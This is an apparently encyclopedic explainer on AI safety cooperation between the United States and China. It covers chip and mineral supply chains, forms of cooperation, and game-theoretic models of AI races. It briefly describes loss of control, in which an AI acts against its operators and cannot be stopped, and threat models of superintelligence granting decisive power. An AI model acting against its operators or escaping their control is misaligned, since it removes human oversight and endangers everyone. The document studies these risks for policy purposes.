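# International cooperation on AI safety between rival states with interdependent supply chains

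## The shared risks, the rival states and the chip supply chain

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint effort of governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is awkward between rivals because each government has to make agreements with a competitor it wants to stay ahead of. The United States and China are the main case. They build most of the world's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and treat each other as military and commercial rivals. Each also relies on the other, or on the other's allies and neighbours, for goods it needs to build AI at today's scale. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are also involved because their firms make most of those goods.

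### Which risks are shared

A shared risk is a danger from AI that would hurt rival states alike, whichever of them built the system. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer stop it, is the clearest example because no government would gain from it. Misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists, is nearly as clear, since an epidemic started with a model's help would spread across borders.

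Cyberattack is the most immediate example. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security holes that experts had missed for decades, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI-driven attacks on American banks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) expected Chinese models to reach similar ability soon, and argued that a model's country of origin matters little to the victims. A criminal gang could use a model from either country to rob banks in both.

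Other harms affect only one side. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign in which China-affiliated hackers used AI against 30 organisations and broke into several. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* describes it as the first documented case of its kind. Whoever ran the campaign gained the victims' secrets. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, is also one-sided. Three large American developers have reported it.

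A single ability can belong to both groups. A model that finds holes in software is a shared risk if criminals get hold of it, but governments can also use it as a weapon. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how Chinese officials changed their view of Mythos. At first they suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American firms would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks stayed exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want rules, but it is partly a fear of the United States, so an agreement that covered only criminals and accidents would leave much of it in place.

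### Compute, training and running a model

AI depends on compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips in data centres supply. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers. In a training run, computers feed the model data, measure the error in its output, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Running the finished model also takes compute, because each fragment of an answer requires new calculations with some or all of the numbers. A developer pays to train each model once, but each new user adds to the cost of running it. A country short of chips therefore has to train less or serve fewer people.

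AI computing power is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s. Real performance can differ from the specification, and for most of Epoch's estimates the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. By this measure, the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

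Ownership of AI chips is concentrated in a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held over 70% of the total at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any of the leading American owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, but Epoch doubts that smuggling comes near closing the gap.

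Yet CSIS puts the American lead in frontier models at only months. This may be partly because American owners rent out most of their chips or use them for things other than frontier training, and partly because of distillation. A state's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how good its best model is, though a better guide to how many people that model can serve.

### From design to finished chip

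Producing an AI chip involves many companies, and several steps are chokepoints, with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off. States usually do this with export controls, which are laws that ban sales of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license for them.

The chip supply chain starts with design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design the chips that make up most of the world's AI compute. Designers need software to lay out the circuits, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core designs. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using data from about 2021, puts American firms' share at 96% of the design software market and 52% of core designs. Arm, a British firm under Japanese ownership, has another 43% of core designs. Lin nevertheless thinks design may be hard to monopolise, because software and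 blueprints are easier to move than machines and China already has a meaningful share of chip design.

Lithography is a much firmer chokepoint. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon disc called a wafer, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which they produce by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second with a laser. Each machine has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML also ships 90% of the next best kind, immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres and a film of water to sharpen the image. These figures are from *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). Nikon of Japan is the only other firm able to make immersion machines for mass production, according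 to ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer*.

China cannot buy EUV machines, but it has several hundred of the older deep ultraviolet ones. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses them to make finer patterns by exposing the most critical layers two to four times. SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre-class chips this way in 2022. (The nanometre figure refers to a manufacturing generation; smaller is newer.) The method is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than the Taiwanese equivalent, and that as few as 20% of the chips work. They argue for tighter controls, and they base their forecast that China will soon make near-frontier chips in bulk on a rough calculation from machine sales. They also put China's current output at only 1 to 2% of the capacity of the American-led industry.

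More companies make the other machines in a chip factory, and China has done better with these. The shares below are for 2024 and come from an analysis of company revenues by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

| Type of machine | What it does | Largest foreign suppliers | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Negligible gain since 2019 |
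| Deposition | Coats the wafer with thin layers | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 7%, up from 2% in 2019 |
| Dry etch | Carves the pattern into a layer | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11%, up 9 points since 2019 |
| Planarisation | Flattens the wafer between steps | United States 60% | Almost 11% in 2023, up from 1.5% in 2022 |
| Advanced packaging tools | Process wafers for joining chips together | United States 65%, Japan 15% | 7%, up 4 points since 2019 |
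| Linear and discrete test tools | Check simpler kinds of chip | United States 16% | 69%, up 24 points since 2019 |

Revenue is a lagging measure of skill, as CSET cautions, and the broad categories make China look slightly stronger than it is. In atomic layer deposition, the most advanced way of coating a wafer, China had less than 1% of the market.

Fabrication, or making the chip itself, happens mostly in Taiwan. Companies that design chips usually hand the work to a foundry, a factory that manufactures other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2026, Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, so SMIC is further behind in AI chips than its near-tie with Samsung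 suggests. Even Huawei relied on Taiwan for most of the roughly 800,000 AI chips it reportedly shipped in 2025, which used TSMC wafers stockpiled before American sanctions took effect, as Fedasiuk and Torres note.

High-bandwidth memory keeps a fast processor from waiting for data by stacking memory chips beside it. Three firms account for essentially the whole market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix of South Korea at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and the American firm Micron at 18% (the figures are rounded). China's CXMT is not on that list, but its share of the market for DRAM, the broader class of working memory, rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

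Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also leads this step, with a method it calls CoWoS. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month and that orders still exceeded its capacity. China is stronger in packaging than in most other steps. CSET counts four Chinese companies among the ten largest contract packaging and testing firms, though that ranking covers ordinary chips as well as AI chips.

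### The minerals, and who depends on whom

The processor in an AI chip is mostly silicon, but the equipment around it needs rarer elements. Gallium goes into lasers and into specialised circuits for high-performance computers and telecommunications. Germanium goes into optical fibre and some fast transistors. Rare earths, a family of 17 metals, go into the strong permanent magnets in precision motors, including the motors in chipmaking machines.

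China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and magnet rare earths. It produced 99% of primary gallium in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026) in *Gallium*, written for the US Geological Survey. Business Standard (2025) cites a report on critical minerals that puts China's share of germanium refining capacity at more than 75%. For magnet rare earths, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share in 2024 at 60% of mining and 91% of refining. China also makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

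Customs figures understate American dependence on Chinese gallium. Between 2021 and 2024, China directly supplied only 18% of American gallium metal imports, less than Canada or Japan. But countries other than China produced only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, while American industry used 19,000. Much of what Canada and Japan sell must therefore start as Chinese metal or recycled scrap. American users held about 3,400 kilograms in stock at the end of 2025, roughly nine weeks' supply.

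China relies on the United States and its allies for machines, memory and advanced fabrication that it has not managed to copy despite years of heavy spending. The United States and its allies rely on China for metals that they know how to refine but mostly stopped refining; American primary gallium production ended in 1987. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, less than TSMC took in during an average hour in the second quarter of 2026. New plants could restore refining outside China, but slowly. In the meantime, the shortage has raised prices for buyers outside China. In 2026 the IEA found gallium about five times as expensive in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times.

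Chip equipment makers also depend on sales to China. Five leading makers sold $38 billion of products there in 2024. Sales to China made up 44% of revenue for Tokyo Electron of Japan and 36% for both ASML and the American firm Applied Materials, according to Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). A government that stops those sales hurts its own companies or an ally's.

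No country owns the whole chip supply chain. ASML relies on the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, as heise online's *Lithography systems* points out, and on light sources from Cymer in California. Any agreement between Washington and Beijing that covers chips would therefore need help from governments and firms that may not be part of the negotiations.

### Forms of cooperation

The forms of cooperation below run from the least to the most demanding. The order is rough, because a large joint laboratory could easily require more of both sides than a modest common standard.

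1. Warnings. One government tells the other about a serious AI accident or misuse over an incident channel, a line agreed in advance. Each side reveals only that something has gone wrong.
2. Exchange of practice. Experts compare how they test models. Singer suggests starting with red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. He would keep back the prompts that draw out sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge in fields like biology.
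3. Joint research. Scientists from both countries work on the same safety problem and share results, perhaps also code or compute. The danger is that a finding which makes models safer may make them more capable too.
4. Common standards. Both governments require the same tests before a model's release, much as carmakers must crash-test a car. Each polices its own companies and takes the other's word that it does likewise.
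5. Verified limits. Both accept a restriction, such as a ceiling on the size of training runs, and each can check that the other complies.

Only the last form involves verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Verification creates a transparency-security trade-off, because inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. One proposed way to avoid this is the hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip or server that reports or limits how the hardware is used. The lighter forms can begin without governments, in Track 2 dialogues, where experts from rival countries meet in an unofficial capacity and often report back to their governments.

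Specialists disagree about how ambitious cooperation should be and whether a deal should include chip export controls. Singer rejects any deal that relaxes the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and wants narrow talks on extreme risks. Paul Triolo, also in the DigiChina forum, would go further and consider letting China use powerful models defensively to protect its critical infrastructure.

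Much of the theory on this subject uses three terms from game theory. A game is a model of a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is the value a party places on a result. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two governments both hide their AI accidents, and neither would gain by disclosing them alone. Hiding them is then an equilibrium, even if both governments would be better off if both disclosed them.

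## Simple games: when mutual restraint is stable

Suppose the United States and China must each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. Each government has four possible payoffs: R if both hold back, T if it races alone, S if it holds back alone, and P if both race. Whether an agreement could last depends largely on whether T is larger than R, that is, whether a government would want to race if it knew that its rival would not.

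### Two games that differ in one number

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best result for a government is racing alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual racing and restraint alone. The first number in each cell below is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

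If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by showing restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. The United States does better by racing in either case, and China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 10 each would get if both showed restraint. A treaty made only of promises doesn't change this, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep to the treaty.

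Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 12 to 2 turns this into a trust dilemma.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States should still race if China races. But if China shows restraint, the United States gets 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both equilibria. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, but one that doubts its rival may race to avoid getting 0. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone.

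The payoffs in the trust dilemma come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), with two of them swapped to correct an apparent error. The paper's table gives 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to a lone racer. With those payoffs, a state would do best to restrain whatever its rival did, so there would be no dilemma. In the paper's text, however, a state races if its rival races, which makes sense only if the lone racer gets 2.

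### Which game the AI race resembles

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable mental work as well as people.) Most of their paper is about the cost of checking what AI systems do, but a short passage on geopolitics gives each country a security score:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

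The rivalry coefficient ψ (psi) measures how much a country minds its rival's strength. Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses for safety therefore loses security if its rival keeps going, so both cut safety to the lowest workable level. They justify the scoring by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a later one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that leaders may speed up to avoid a loss of sovereignty they see as certain and immediate, despite the risk of an AI catastrophe they see as only probable and distant.

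The security score leaves out the harm that unsafe AI would do. A country's own capability always adds to its score, so racing raises the score whatever the value of ψ. The result need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose capability is 1 for a country that restrains and 2 for one that races, and ψ is 0.5. Mutual restraint then gives each side 0.5 and mutual racing gives each side 1, so both score higher when both race. By this score alone, mutual racing is worse for both only if ψ is above 1. If ψ is 1 or less, any dilemma has to come from the harm that unsafe AI would do. But that harm may be large enough to make racing alone worse for a country than mutual restraint. The passage describes governments that care only about relative power, but it gives no evidence that governments are like that.

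Katzke and Futerman start from the case for racing and try to turn it against itself. That case assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that racing would then be terrible even for a state that raced alone:

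- Rivals who expected to end up at its mercy might attack its data centres and chip plants before it finished. Secrecy would be unlikely to protect a project that size, and if spies got in, the rivals could simply keep pace.
- ASI could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power only if its abilities leapt ahead very quickly, which is also when people would find it hardest to control.
- Even a controlled ASI would give enormous power to the few people running it. An American project meant to defend democracy might end democracy at home.

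All three points lower T, but they depend on the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which some specialists doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it is not obvious that the winner would get one. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons.

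If Fearon is right to doubt the size of the prize, losing the race is less frightening, which raises S. But rivals would also have less reason to bomb the leader's data centres, which raises T. Such doubts therefore weaken both the argument for racing and part of Katzke and Futerman's argument against it.

A RAND model makes the comparison between prize and danger explicit. In the one-shot version by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

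(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Say the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first. The gain is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. A danger worth 10 leaves the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma, and a danger worth 30 puts them in a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

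### How sure each side must be

In a trust dilemma, a government's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. Call that probability p. A government that restrains can expect pR + (1 − p)S. One that races can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the government would lose by racing against a restrained rival, weighted by the chance that the rival is restrained. The right side is what it would lose by restraining against a racing rival, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the lowest belief at which restraint pays:

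p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, this is 1 / (8 + 1), or one ninth. A government should restrain even if it thinks there is about an 89% chance that its rival will race. That result is fragile, as a few changes to T and S show when R stays at 10 and P at 1.

| Case | T | S | Lowest belief at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 2 | 0 | 1/9, about 0.11 |
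| Racing alone is nearly as good as mutual restraint | 9 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Restraining alone is a calamity | 2 | −20 | 21/29, about 0.72 |
| Racing alone is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 0 | None: a prisoner's dilemma |

Katzke and Futerman argue that as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, a state needs less confidence that its rival will show restraint, so an agreement could survive quite imperfect verification. But that gap is 9 in every row of the table. The required confidence changes because of the payoffs when only one state races, which they discuss much less.

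Their assumptions also point to a very low S. A state that puts survival first would regard being at a rival's mercy as about the worst possible outcome, much more than 1 point worse than a mutual race. In their example, the United States is close to building ASI and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore races because the risk is lower, although it knows that doing so may destroy humanity.

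Suppose the worst outcome counts as −1 and every other outcome as 0. The United States in this example would then restrain only if it were at least 90% sure that there was no Chinese project, compared with only 11% under the payoff table. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a reasonable case that the race is a trust dilemma, but it does not show that the trust required is small.

A higher chance of catastrophe makes restraint easier, but a government may still need a lot of confidence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that a state could safely forgo AGI only if it put the chance of doom well above 50%. Ash reasoned that a rival that secretly built a well-behaved AGI would win, and that it would then be too late to build one in response. In the essay's model, the 50% figure holds only if doom is no worse than victory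 is good. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make the game a trust dilemma, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

These percentages mark where an agreement becomes possible. At that point T equals R, and each side must be certain that the other will restrain itself. Suppose doom is still nine times as bad as victory is good, but its probability rises to 20%. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, a government needs to be 44% sure that its rival will restrain itself. If defeat is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. The essay is right that the fear of losing cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can make the necessary trust much harder to establish.

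In the RAND model, p* is simply the expected gain from accelerating alone divided by the size of the danger, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. If the gain is 20 and the danger is 30, each country has to be two-thirds sure that the other will show restraint. The danger would have to be 180 for one-ninth confidence to be enough.

The type of game also affects what a simple pause agreement could achieve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect a net loss, because they expect to lose more by coming second. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That is correct for a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma a pause can succeed without changing the payoffs if it raises each side's confidence above p*. Announcements, inspections or a record of kept promises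 might all do this.

### Repeated choices and slow detection

Because governments make AI policy year after year, the prospect of future punishment can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both sides follow a grim trigger strategy, in which they restrain until one sees the other cheat and then both race forever. Let d be the value of a payoff one round from now as a fraction of its value today, so that a patient government has a d close to 1. Suppose cheating goes unseen for k rounds.

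A government that cheats gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. One that keeps the agreement gets R in every round. When all the future rounds are discounted and added up, the first k rounds carry a share 1 − d^k of the total weight and the later ones carry d^k. Restraint is therefore at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − d^k)T + d^k P

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right side is larger when cheating is more tempting. The left side shrinks as detection gets slower or governments less patient.

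In the prisoner's dilemma above, with T = 12, R = 10 and P = 1, the right side is 2/11, or about 0.18. If each round is worth 90% of the one before, keeping the agreement for ever is worth 100 in today's terms. Cheating unseen for 16 rounds and then racing for ever is worth 99.6. At 17 rounds cheating is worth 101.7, and the agreement fails. If a successful cheat gets 30 a round instead of 12, the agreement holds only if the other side notices within three rounds. The inspection required therefore depends on how much a state could gain by cheating, and a quick look at satellite photographs might be enough for some agreements but not others.

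Mutual restraint would break down if both sides knew in advance when the game would end. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last round, so both cheat. Since that is certain, restraint in the round before brings no reward, and both cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

A bigger problem for AI is that cheating once might be enough to win permanently. The condition above assumes that a state that cheats gets only P in later rounds. If a secret project gave that state permanent dominance, it would get T in every round instead, and restraint would be in its interest only if R were at least as large as T, however patient the governments were. In a prisoner's dilemma T is larger than R, so repetition would no longer make restraint stable.

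Abraham and colleagues consider an in-between case, in which countries collect ordinary benefits from AI each round until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round and ends the game. Suppose AGI brings the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a gain of 20 and a danger of 10, and that in each round without AGI a country gets 5 if both keep to the baseline, 3 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone. Under their formula, restraint enforced by a grim trigger is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half. Above that, the game is likely to end too soon for the threat of punishment to deter acceleration. If this is roughly right, an agreement is easiest to keep while AGI seems far off, which is also when governments are least likely to feel they need one.

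*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause, though either may secretly carry on. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two return to an open race. If it finds out too late, the breakout is final. In the notation used here, Gan's payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R) / (T − P), or 0.7 / 2.2, which is about 32%. The repeated game has the same threshold formula, but it applies to d^k instead of the chance of timely discovery.

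If inspection only just met the 32% requirement, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Inspection that weak works only by deterring cheating, so it would give little protection against a government that misjudged the odds or wanted dominance more than Gan assumes.

The time available to catch cheating also shrinks. Compute keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a follower that broke the agreement would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive each month to keep the same chance of detecting cheating in time. In Gan's example, the inspections needed would cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if they cost half as much. This cost includes only resources, not the exposure of any military secrets that inspectors might see.

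### The assumptions behind the payoffs

All these results depend on assumed numbers. Gan admits that no evidence guides the values given to national survival and control, which produce all four payoffs. A reader replying to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* questioned whether leaders see doom as so much worse than victory. The reader pointed out that a leader who expected advanced AI to cure ageing might see a fast victory as a chance to live more or less for ever instead of dying.

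How much the choice of numbers matters can be seen in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, who work out what states would do at different costs of catastrophe. They assume that a state which races to ASI and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

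- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above that, each restrains whatever the other does.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Even if it is right, we can't infer from it how the US or Chinese government weighs catastrophe against victory. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead in AI.

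Their model also covers a case that the symmetrical tables leave out, in which one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states restrain, and catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best to race, because racing is its only real chance of winning. In this case, an agreement would have to offer the laggard something beyond safety, such as a share of the benefits.

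Leaders may also disagree about the danger. If American leaders think racing alone would be a disaster and Chinese leaders think it would be a triumph, China races whatever it expects of the United States, and the United States, foreseeing this, races too. Restraint can also fail if a state merely suspects that its rival sees little danger. In the row of the table where a state has to be 72% sure of its rival's restraint, a 30% chance that the rival's leaders think the danger is slight would limit its confidence to 70%. Restraint would then fail even if every leader who took the danger seriously could be trusted. A government that wants an agreement therefore has to convince its rival that the danger is real, as well as promise restraint.

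Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders *believe* AGI can do, so fear of a first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of a takeover by whoever reaches superintelligence first could set off an arms race.

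Finally, each state contains many actors with different payoffs. In the United States, companies do most of the AI development, and presidents face elections every four years. A leader who expects to leave office soon may care much less about later punishment. In the repeated game above, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the longest detection delay the agreement can survive from 16 rounds to four. Internal divisions can also help an agreement, because a secret project would need many people to stay silent. Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowers among the ways to expose such a project.

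## Models of a race in which states trade safety for speed

In the games above, a state either races or holds back. In practice it can also race carefully or carelessly, for example by letting its developers test a new AI system for six weeks instead of six months. Another family of models lets each competitor choose how much safety to give up for speed. In these models the danger depends heavily on how close the competitors are in the race and what they know about each other.

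### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

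A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success no better than a disaster when e = 1. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, almost any team can take the lead by dropping its precautions.

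In a race between two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each team chooses a safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, so its expected payoff rises by 0.01s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss balance when s is one half, so both teams choose that level and half of all such races end in disaster.

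If both teams can see both capabilities and one leads by 0.3, the laggard can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.8, the laggard can win by choosing just under 0.5, and it prefers a nearly even chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it, which happens at 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race between enemies who can see each other's capabilities is extremely dangerous.

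Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

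In every row, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but it can win only if its rival is weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are closely matched will also skimp on safety, which is why risk in the third row is higher in the last column than when teams know only their own capability. Lower enmity reverses that order in the fourth row, because a trailing team that minds losing less gives up sooner.

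Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams then makes a weak, reckless winner less likely. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that adding competitors can be dangerous, because beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

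### When openness calms a race and when it sharpens one

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp is the exponential function, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 98% of the time if m is 20.

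Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, revealing both states' capabilities makes the race safer if decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is higher. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, even if they know they are close. With openness, a weak state also learns that its rival is far ahead, so it stops taking risks in the hope that the rival is weak too. When luck matters little, the result is much like that of Armstrong and colleagues.

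Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Knowing about this gap might have calmed the race, but secrecy had hidden it. The public launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed a close contest, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months, after one failed attempt. These cases fit the model only loosely. The missile race was dangerous mainly because of the weapons it produced, much less because anyone skimped on safety to finish first.

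The paper recommends disclosure while a technology is young and progress is uncertain, but finds secrecy safer near the end of the race. It cites a survey in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every job by 2060. By the paper's reasoning, a government that now expects much faster and more predictable progress would be in a more decisive race and should be more wary of revealing how far it has got.

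Competitors in these models choose once, so knowledge of a rival's position only affects how desperate they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Each firm can promise to keep to the pace of safety research and to race forever if the other goes faster. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

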